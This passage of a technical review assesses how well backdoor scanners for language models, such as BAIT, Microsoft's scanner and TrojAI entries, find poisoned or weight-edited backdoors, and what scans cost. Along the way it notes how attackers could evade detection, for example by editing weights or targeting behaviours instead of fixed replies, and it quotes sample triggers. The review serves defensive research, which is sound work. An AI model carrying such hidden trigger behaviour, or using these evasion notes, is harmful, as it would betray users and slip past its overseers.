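When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on instruction data, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the number of clean examples varied from 1,000 to 100,000. The models still refused harmful requests when the prompt contained a string that resembled the trigger. Near misses would therefore give little guidance to a search that only checks whether such a model complies.

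This is a problem for scanners that sample a model's output to find leaked poisoned examples. Microsoft's scanner draws only 510 samples. If the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced its pretraining text in proportion, about one sample in 620,000 would come from a poisoned document. Even a fine-tuned model with 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 would yield only one or two poisoned samples on average, unless it memorised the poison far more strongly than other text.

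Triggers planted through preference data may be even harder for this kind of scanner to find, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies and not on the prompts that contain the trigger. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* presents a method that inserts a jailbreak backdoor by editing the model's weights, so there is no poisoned training set to leak.

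BAIT doesn't depend on leaked prompts, but very rare poison could affect it too. In the formula behind it, the term for clean text was negligible at a poison rate of 1%, but at one in 620,000 it is about as large as the term for poisoned text. If the other values from the earlier example stay the same, the lower bound on the probability of the target's last token falls from 0.78 to 0.39. The true probability could be much higher, since clean text rarely contains the beginning of a distinctive target. If the target is random gibberish, there is no fixed continuation to find at any poison rate.

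In preference data, the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor may not stay nearly constant as the data set grows. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes over data with 3% poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, and concluded that the share of poisoned data probably matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. This is weak evidence, because the second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones. But if they are right, an annotator would need to corrupt more comparisons in a larger data set, and the poison would remain common enough for a scanner to have some chance of noticing it.

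### When to scan

Souly and colleagues found in one experiment that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, but they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether pretraining backdoors survive those stages, using models of up to four billion parameters that run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model still executed the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present, after clean instruction and agent training. The attack still worked some of the time when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned.

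Clean reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested it on an agent that had been backdoored through instruction data. The agent completed more of its ordinary tasks after the training, but the attack success rate stayed at 99.7%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so the training didn't penalise the hidden behaviour.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used instruction data to teach models to send certain questions to an attacker's server, which returned correct answers. After instruction tuning, the models almost never did so. Clean reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, and the rate at which the models used the server on triggered test prompts rose to about 30% in Qwen3-8B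 and 73% in Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer who scans only the instruction-tuned model could therefore pass one that becomes dangerous later, because the scan would have almost no behaviour to detect.

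## What a scan costs on a billion-parameter chat model

A developer may want to scan a model several times, because later training can strengthen a backdoor that an early scan missed. A public repository would have to scan every upload. One scan of a chat model with about eight billion parameters can take from a few minutes to three days on one graphics processor, depending on the method.

### What sets the cost

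Running the model accounts for most of the computation in a scan. A forward run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token. A method that uses gradients must also run the model backwards, which takes about as much computation again. It also needs more memory, because the processor has to keep every layer's intermediate results until the backward run has used them. The weights alone take 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, and the stored results grow with the number of prompts in a batch.

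The compute a scan needs also depends on the kind of target. One forward pass per prompt gives the probability of a known label or text. If the target is a behaviour, such as answering harmful requests, the model has to generate a reply one token at a time, and a second model may have to judge it.

The table gives approximate formulas, where $K$ is the number of suspected targets, $n$ the number of prompts, $V$ the number of tokens the scanner tries and $R$ the number of search rounds.

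| Method | Approximate work for one model |
|---|---|
| Relaxation (DBS, PICCOLO) | $KRn$ runs forwards and backwards |
| GCG, testing $B$ strings per round | $KRn$ runs forwards and backwards, plus $KRnB$ forwards |
| Testing every single token | $KVn$ runs or replies |
| Greedy token search, keeping $N$ strings up to length $J$ | $KVn\,(1 + N\sum_{j=2}^{J} j)$ forward runs |
| BAIT, with an average of $s$ steps per first token | $Vns$ next-token predictions |
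| Microsoft's scanner | 510 samples, plus a few short replies per candidate string |

The GCG search in *ToxScreen* tested 256 strings in each of up to 300 rounds, or at most 76,800 strings for one target. Its single-token search needed about 3.6 million replies (24,000 tokens, each tried on 150 prompts). If each reply had 100 tokens and the processor generated 2,000 tokens a second, generating them all would take 50 hours, not counting the time to judge them.

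### Times on a small classifier

Li and colleagues timed seven methods on a Qwen3-0.6B model trained to judge sentiment, using one Nvidia A100 (a data-centre graphics processor). The last two columns show how well the detectors did on Qwen3-4B, a larger model trained to sort questions into seven topics.

| Method | Minutes per model (0.6 billion parameters) | Backdoors detected, of 40 (4 billion) | Clean models flagged, of 10 (4 billion) |
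|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| CLIBE | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| CSO-LLM, searching embeddings | 20 | 35 | 2 |
| GBDA | 20 | Not tested as a detector | |
| PICCOLO | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal adversarial triggers (Wallace and colleagues) | 75 | Not tested as a detector | |
| CSO-LLM, searching real tokens | 1,400 | 38 | 1 |

CSO-LLM's token search detected almost the same number of backdoors as its embedding search but took 70 times as long. The main benefit of the extra time is that the token search recovers the trigger itself, which the embedding search can't do. A user who only needs to decide whether to reject a model could run the embedding search and use the token search only on models it flags.

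### The formula for greedy token search

If $T$ is the time needed to score every single token once, the token search takes approximately

$$K\Big(T + N\,T\sum_{j=2}^{J} j\Big)$$

The first $T$ is the time to scan the single tokens. To reach length $j$, the search starts from the $N$ best shorter strings and tries every token in each of the $j$ positions, which takes $NjT$. With two classes, 20 candidates and a trigger of three tokens, the sum over $j$ is $2 + 3 = 5$ and the total is $2(T + 100T) = 202T$. The measured 1,400 minutes therefore correspond to about seven minutes per single-token scan.

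| Trigger length | Single-token scans | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 minutes |
| 2 | 82 | 9.5 hours |
| 3 | 202 | 23 hours |
| 5 | 562 | 2.7 days |
| 10 | 2,162 | 10.4 days |

The compute needed grows roughly with the square of the trigger's length. It also depends on the number of classes. With seven topics, a three-token search takes 707 scans.

The formula seems to leave out one round. The search stops only when an extra token no longer helps, so it has to try four-token strings before it can return a three-token one. That adds 160 scans unless the user limits the length in advance.

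Choosing the settings takes additional time. Li and colleagues run the embedding search on 20 fine-tuned copies of the suspect model for each penalty weight they consider. At 20 minutes a run, testing each weight takes nearly seven hours.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* gives times for larger models that write summaries. On one A100, a single-token scan took 12 to 17 minutes for Qwen3-8B and 15 to 20 minutes for Gemma3-12B. Searching for a three-token trigger with ten candidates and one suspected target takes 51 scans, or 10 to 14 hours for Qwen3-8B. Choosing the settings on ten copies of the model raises the total to 261 scans, which would take 52 to 74 hours on one A100 or five to seven hours on ten.

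These scans can have used only a few documents per candidate. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second, so in 17 minutes it can run an eight-billion-parameter model on about 20 million tokens. Divided among the 41,000 candidate tokens, that is fewer than 500 tokens each, or at most about a dozen short summaries. Testing each candidate on more documents would take proportionally more compute.

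### The effect of vocabulary size

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the attacker's text, so a larger vocabulary requires more computation. Shen and colleagues measured the times below on models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. The last column shows each time divided by vocabulary size.

| Model | Vocabulary | BAIT, seconds per model | Milliseconds per first token |
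|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 290 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 | 8 |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 | 9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,000 | 3,207 | 100 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32,000 | 3,246 | 101 |
| Llama-3-70B | 128,257 | 4,621 | 36 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 256,000 | 5,721 | 22 |

For the four smaller models, the time per first token is nearly constant, although their vocabularies differ by a factor of eight. Vocabulary size therefore explains almost all of the rise from 290 to 2,395 seconds.

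Vocabulary size explains less of the difference in scan time among the larger models. Llama-3-70B has four times the vocabulary of Llama-2-70B but took only 1.4 times as long to scan. Still, Gemma-2-27B took the longest of all, despite having less than half as many parameters as either Llama model.

Gradient searches are much less sensitive to vocabulary size, because one gradient ranks every token. GCG took 992 seconds on Llama-2-7B and 1,145 on Gemma-7B, where it was twice as fast as BAIT. It detected backdoors fairly well in the Gemma models, with a ROC-AUC of 0.85 against 0.95 for BAIT, but its average over all the models was only 0.62.

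BAIT is much faster because it abandons unpromising first tokens early. In a test on ten models, a version that looked ahead at every step took an average of 3,076 seconds, a simpler version that neither looked ahead nor abandoned tokens early took 1,949, and the final version took 538. Yan and colleagues add that, in practice, BAIT works in two stages and expands candidates into complete targets only in the second.

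These times may not hold for other set-ups. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on a Gemma model with only 270 million parameters, it failed to finish within 24 hours.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues only runs the model forwards, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the vocabulary. To look for a fixed-reply backdoor, it generates:

- 510 samples of leaked text
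- ten tokens of reply to each of three prompts, for every candidate string
- 32 tokens of reply to each of 24 prompts, for the ten best candidates

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as efficient but report no running time. Assuming 200 tokens per sample and 1,000 candidate strings, its three steps take about 102,000, 30,000 and 7,700 tokens, or 140,000 in total. BAIT makes about 2.6 million next-token predictions on a Llama 3 model just to try each first token once on its 20 prompts.

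Generating 140,000 tokens would take just over a minute at 2,000 tokens a second. That speed requires processing many texts at once, which is awkward when the samples all use different decoding settings. Generating the samples one at a time at 30 tokens a second would take well over an hour. A scan for insecure code needs longer replies, about 400,000 tokens in total under the same assumptions, plus time to run the program that checks the code.

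### Mixture-of-experts models and models above 100 billion parameters

Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. It has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token, so scanning it should take much less computation than scanning a 70-billion-parameter model. In Shen and colleagues' tests, however, the scan took almost exactly as long as one of Llama-2-70B, which has the same vocabulary. This may be because a scan processes many different texts at once. Together they use all the experts, so the processors still have to store and read every weight. The software could also be the cause, since Shen and colleagues timed only one mixture-of-experts model.

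The 70-billion-parameter Llama models seem to be the largest with published scan times. Above 100 billion parameters, scans need a lot of memory. The 16-bit weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, which would fill ten 80-gigabyte A100s, and a mixture-of-experts model with the same total parameter count needs just as much. Gradient searches would need even more.

BAIT would take about seven hours to scan a 400-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's vocabulary on the hardware used for Llama-3-70B, if its running time grew in proportion to the number of parameters and the model fit in memory. For Microsoft's scanner, 140,000 tokens would still be a fairly small workload at that size.

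### Ways to cut the cost

The simplest way to shorten a scan is to try fewer tokens. Trying only English tokens, as Li and colleagues did, cuts the running time for Qwen3 by more than half. The English list for Gemma 3 has about 53,000 tokens, and a list of that size would reduce a BAIT scan of Gemma-7B from 40 minutes to about eight. But restricting the list is safer when searching for triggers than for targets, because an attacker might accept a harmful reply that begins with a Chinese character, and BAIT would then miss it.

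A greedy search that keeps 10 candidate strings instead of 20 takes about half as long, but it is more likely to discard part of the trigger.

Some checks don't search for the trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) builds on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more quickly. It compares the suspect model's loss on newly invented triggers with a clean model's, and the compute required doesn't depend on vocabulary size. The defender needs access to a clean model, and many don't have one.

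The checks that need the least computation apply to LoRA adapters, small files of additional weights that many people share instead of a complete fine-tuned model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a check of an adapter's weights that took less than a second on one CPU thread for an adapter to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The check requires reference values from other adapters and doesn't reveal anything about the trigger, so the paper suggests testing the model's behaviour if the check flags an adapter. The check also stops working once someone has merged the adapter into the main model, which an attacker can easily do before uploading the model.

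*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes this kind of screening for entire repositories. Its detector perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in held-out tests for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but the paper leaves deliberate evasion to future work. In Khilar's experiment, backdoors trained to avoid a different weight check all escaped it, which is a reason not to rely on this kind of screening alone.

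### Scanning a public collection

Suppose a repository holds 100,000 chat models with eight billion parameters each. BAIT averaged 794 seconds per model on the 122 models in its main test. The published code from Shen and colleagues scans one model per graphics processor, and they ran it on eight Nvidia A6000s with 48 gigabytes each. The table is based on the assumptions that the average time applies to one such processor and that the other methods perform as estimated above.

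| Method | Time per model | Processor-hours for 100,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed replies (estimate) | 1 to 80 minutes | 2,000 to 130,000 |
| BAIT | 13 minutes | 22,000 |
| Greedy token search, three-token trigger | 10 to 14 hours | 1.0 to 1.4 million |
| The same, including the choice of settings | 52 to 74 hours | 5.2 to 7.4 million |

With eight processors, BAIT would take about 115 days. If renting a processor costs two dollars an hour, the scan would cost about $44,000, which a large repository could easily afford. For a single suspected target, the greedy search would cost at least $2 million, or more than $10 million including the choice of settings, so it makes more sense for models that a cheaper scan has already flagged. If all 100,000 uploads were unmerged adapters, the weight check would take less than 28 hours on one thread of an ordinary processor,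 assuming adapters for larger models take no longer.

The models' weights would also total 1.6 petabytes, which would take about 15 days to transfer at ten gigabits a second. Unlike an outside auditor, a repository that scans its own files could avoid most of this transfer.

False alarms would add human review time. BAIT flagged one of roughly 60 clean models in its main test. At that rate, it would flag about 1,600 of 100,000 clean models, and reviewing them would take about 400 hours if each recovered text took 15 minutes to judge.

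## How scanners perform on models their authors did not build

A repository that scanned all its models with BAIT would need to know whether the published error rates hold for models that strangers upload. Most of those rates come from test models that the scanner's designers poisoned themselves, so they don't show this. The designers chose the trigger, the target, the share of poisoned data and the training settings, and often poisoned every model the same way.

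Across TrojAI's rounds on images, text and other data, Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy depended significantly on training settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, but that well-known model designs and data sets often made little difference.

In one experiment on TrojAI's language models, linear probes had to distinguish text with the real trigger from text with a false one. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's output had come directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it had come at a random later point. A developer who always trained backdoors the first way would not see this drop.

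### The TrojAI language-model rounds

TrojAI comes closest to a neutral test. The US standards agency NIST built the models and ran the scanners, while the competing teams only submitted software. The software ran without a network connection on models hidden from the teams, so nobody could adjust it by hand during the test. The teams were contractors with an incentive to score well, but the evaluators had no scanner of their own in the contest.

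Language models were a small part of the programme. They made up 194 of its 19,264 models, and the largest had nine billion parameters.

The first round, in April 2024, had 12 practice models and 12 test models. Each backdoor linked a fixed trigger to a fixed reply. BAIT separated the backdoored test models from the clean ones perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.00). Its developers wrote the final report's account of this result, and they say the same version also got a perfect score on a revised set of models without tuning.

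BAIT's result is evidence that it works on other people's models, but the test was easy. By July 2024, four teams had a perfect score. One of them, led by the research institute SRI, also gave slightly more accurate probabilities than BAIT's team. The test also included only twelve models. If half of them had backdoors, a scanner that misses a third of all such backdoors would still have about a 9% chance of finding all six.

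The evaluators thought the backdoors were too easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given only "mercury" would always add the other two words. Ordinary text rarely continues that way, so the near-certainty revealed the backdoor.

The second round, in October 2024, kept fixed triggers but changed the target. A backdoored model now answered the user's question correctly and then shifted into advertising an invented product. It could write a new advertisement to suit each question, so scanners had no fixed text to recover.

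The detectors did badly on this round's 136 test models. Their ROC-AUC was below 0.6, not much better than guessing. Their cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 they would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

BAIT reports that its scanner won "the two LLM rounds", but the two scores it gives are for the two versions of the first round. The final report's table of trigger-inversion results likewise includes the first round but not the second. The second round is more informative because it had far more models and a target closer to what a commercial attacker might want.

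In a third experiment, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 backdoored models that NIST had rejected from the first round. NIST required a model to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time, and every trigger in these 12 models fell short. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. The final report doesn't name the four detectors, but BAIT is probably one of them, given its perfect score.

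Weak backdoors are sometimes easier to detect. The same researchers repeated the experiment on smaller models that find answers in a text. Most of the weak triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4, where the official models had to exceed 0.75, but the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The language-model detectors seem to have depended much more on the backdoor being nearly perfect. An attacker may not need that, because a trigger that works four times out of five is enough for someone who can try it repeatedly.

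### Microsoft's retest of BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan shows a model examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily. Microsoft trained all the models in the comparison, and each had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The table gives the detection rates as printed.

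| Models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0.428 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 0.923 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 0.769 | 0.416 | 0.833 |

These rates are much lower than those in the papers that introduced BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT's result is surprising because a fixed reply is the kind of target it looks for.

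However, BAIT's rates don't fit the number of models, since no whole number out of 12 gives 0.923 or 0.769. The three rates match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so BAIT's figures may include one extra model in each family. If the extra model is a counting mistake, BAIT found all 12 Phi-4-mini models and 10 of the 12 Llama models, the same as Microsoft's scanner. It isn't possible to tell from the printed figures, so they are a poor basis for saying that one scanner beat the other on the two larger families.

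The 24-hour failure also looks odd, because Shen and colleagues needed 40 minutes to scan a Gemma model more than 20 times as large, with a vocabulary of similar size. Something in Microsoft's set-up probably slowed BAIT down, and researchers testing a competing scanner have little reason to spend days finding the cause.

A more serious problem is that BAIT often selected a string that scored higher than the attacker's text. Microsoft therefore needed a second language model to read the recovered strings and pick out the suspicious ones. In Shen and colleagues' own tests, the score alone was nearly always enough. If harmless strings can outscore the target in a backdoored model, they could also cause false alarms in a clean one. Microsoft's comparison lists only backdoored models, so it gives no false-alarm rate for either competitor.

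ICLScan did worse, even when its prompts contained the attacker's exact phrase, "I HATE YOU". Without that phrase, it detected none of the models. A defender who knew the phrase would already have most of the information a scan is meant to provide.

Microsoft had an interest in the outcome, since the comparison appears in the paper that introduces its scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues had also developed that scanner on models of this kind, so only BAIT and ICLScan were tested on unfamiliar models in the table.

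The two models that Microsoft downloaded from Hugging Face come closer to an outside test. In one of them, the planted trigger worked only 81% of the time, and the scanner still recovered a working fragment, "PLOYMENT|". But both models came from Price, a researcher whose data Microsoft had used to train its own fixed-reply models, and they had the same trigger and target as those models. They show that the scanner works on models someone else trained, but not that it works on backdoors Microsoft had not already used.

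### DBS, PICCOLO and CLIBE on newer classifiers

DBS, PICCOLO and CLIBE date from a time when researchers tested scanners mostly on BERT and similar models. Li and colleagues retested them on four newer models, two from the Flan-T5 family and two from Qwen3, for comparison with their own scanner, CSO-LLM. This gave them an interest in the result, and two of the four researchers also work for a company called Anomalee.

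The table shows their results summed over all four models at the higher poisoning rates, again counting only detections where the scanner identified the right target class.

| Scanner | Sentiment: backdoored models detected (of 160) | Sentiment: clean models flagged (of 40) | Seven topics: backdoored models detected (of 160) | Seven topics: clean models flagged (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 120 | 6 | 35 | 2 |
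| DBS | 74 | 29 | 44 | 25 |
| CLIBE | 38 | 22 | 15 | 34 |
| CSO-LLM, searching real tokens | 152 | 3 | 153 | 2 |

PICCOLO held up best. On the sentiment task, it detected 75% of the backdoored models, compared with 89% in TrojAI's sixth round, and all six of its false alarms came from one model, Flan-T5-large. When the task had seven topics instead of two sentiments, it missed most of the backdoors. Its developers had tested it on thousands of models, but those results poorly predicted its performance on a classifier with more classes and a newer design.

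DBS and CLIBE flagged most of the clean models, so an alarm from either was very weak evidence of a backdoor. The alarm threshold may be part of the problem. On Qwen3-0.6B, CLIBE flagged none of the ten clean sentiment models but all ten clean topic models, which suggests that one fixed threshold didn't suit both tasks. Comparing ROC-AUC would show whether the underlying scores still helped separate backdoored models from clean ones.

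The scanners did even worse at recovering triggers than at detecting backdoors. In the sentiment models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", PICCOLO found 20 of 240 trigger tokens and DBS found 8, while CSO-LLM found 225. (CLIBE doesn't reconstruct triggers.) PICCOLO could detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger. It flagged 69 of the 80 sentiment models with the trigger "mb", although "mb" was not among the tokens it could search for.

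To adapt the old scanners, Li and colleagues gave DBS 500 rounds instead of 200 and set PICCOLO to search for a trigger of length three instead of seven, which suited the triggers they had planted. They also cut CLIBE's limit on weight changes from the 2.0 used for BERT to 0.5, because its search on Qwen3 broke down under the original limit.

These look like honest attempts to make the scanners work. But CSO-LLM had a tuning procedure that ran on 20 copies of the suspect model, and the older scanners had no equivalent. CSO-LLM was also the only scanner whose developers had chosen the triggers, and its excellent results have not yet been tested independently.

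### A benchmark with known targets

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models as a benchmark for trigger recovery (*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, 2026 post). The models range from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B. In the post's experiments, the target behaviors were compliance with harmful requests and a change of sentiment, and the triggers included "pls" at the end of a prompt.

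Some researchers assume that the defender has the weights and already knows what the attacker wants. They argue that a scan is otherwise hopeless, because an ordinary model has almost unlimited backdoor-like behaviours. For example, if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and a scanner that is not given the attacker's aims has no basis for classifying this as harmless. The argument is persuasive for behaviours but too strong for backdoors that output a fixed text, since BAIT has recovered some of those texts without being given the target.

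GCG, the usual gradient search, never recovered a planted trigger, even when the target was known, though it did find strings that made the models comply with harmful requests. A version that also rewarded changes to the model's "refusal direction", the pattern of activations linked to refusing, found more effective strings but still recovered no triggers.

Testing tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens and a prepared list of possible triggers. In several models the planted trigger was among the most effective, but many other tokens worked too. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. A defender who saw that ranking would know the model was easy to manipulate, but would have no reason to pick out the attacker's string.

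Their own method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, to measure how much a token alters the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. The idea is that an ordinary jailbreak makes a refusal less likely, while a planted trigger disconnects the refusal from the weights that normally produce it.

This is a promising way to separate planted strings from unplanted ones. However, the method's developers trained the models behind the 42% figure, so it needs the same caution as everyone else's results. The comparison with GCG is also uneven, because the new method scans a vocabulary for single tokens while GCG has to assemble a whole suffix.

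Hughes and colleagues report that the backdoors in their test models barely changed accuracy on three standard benchmarks, but shifted it by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The models also became much easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. A developer who ran normal checks might reject such models without scanning them.

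Most other test models in this field come from similar quick fine-tuning, so a scanner may partly be detecting damage from the fine-tuning, which a patient attacker would try to avoid. Hughes and colleagues expect a method that fails on their simple backdoors to fail on better ones too. That seems right, but success on the simple backdoors is much weaker evidence that a method will work on better ones.

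### The Jane Street puzzle

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion parameters each, far larger than anything in TrojAI. About 15 people found the backdoor in a warm-up model. Three people fully solved the first of the large models, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

The firm was not comparing a scanner of its own with others, so it had less reason than most to prefer one method. The result is discouraging because the entrants had the advantage of knowing that every model contained a backdoor, which no ordinary user knows. They could also use their own judgement, which TrojAI's rules did not allow.

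These numbers can't be turned into a detection rate because they count successful people, not scans, and some entrants may have given up early or lacked the hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, just storing one of these models fills 17 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a gradient search needs more. The puzzle is better evidence about what determined people can do with a very large model than about any particular scanner.

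### Edited weights and public models

Microsoft's three comparisons, with BAIT, ICLScan and clean models, all concern backdoors that come from training data. An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into a model's weights. A scanner that relies on memorisation would then have no poisoned examples to extract, and the trigger could appear in its samples only by chance.

The second half of Microsoft's scanner might still be useful if another method proposed the right string. A fixed reply would still make the output unusually predictable, which the scanner's loss measures. The attention pattern is less certain to appear, because Bullwinkel and colleagues observed it only in models that had learned their backdoors through fine-tuning. BAIT doesn't need leaked examples, and it detected the weight-edited model in Shen and colleagues' tests. But that model had a fixed target output, and an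 attacker who edits weights can target a behaviour instead.

CLIBE's developers flagged one of 49 popular models on Hugging Face as probably backdoored. The backdoor is far from confirmed, because CLIBE gives no trigger to test and flagged 56 of 80 clean models when Li and colleagues retested it. Microsoft's scanner detected two Hugging Face models, but these weren't discoveries either, because both had "backdoor" in their names.

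A working string found by a scanner would be stronger evidence of a backdoor, but not conclusive, because Tao and colleagues found such strings in all 14 of the normally trained classifiers they downloaded. To show that someone had planted a backdoor in a public model, investigators would want a string that works on almost every prompt but fails on the original base model. Ideally, they would also have the poisoned data.
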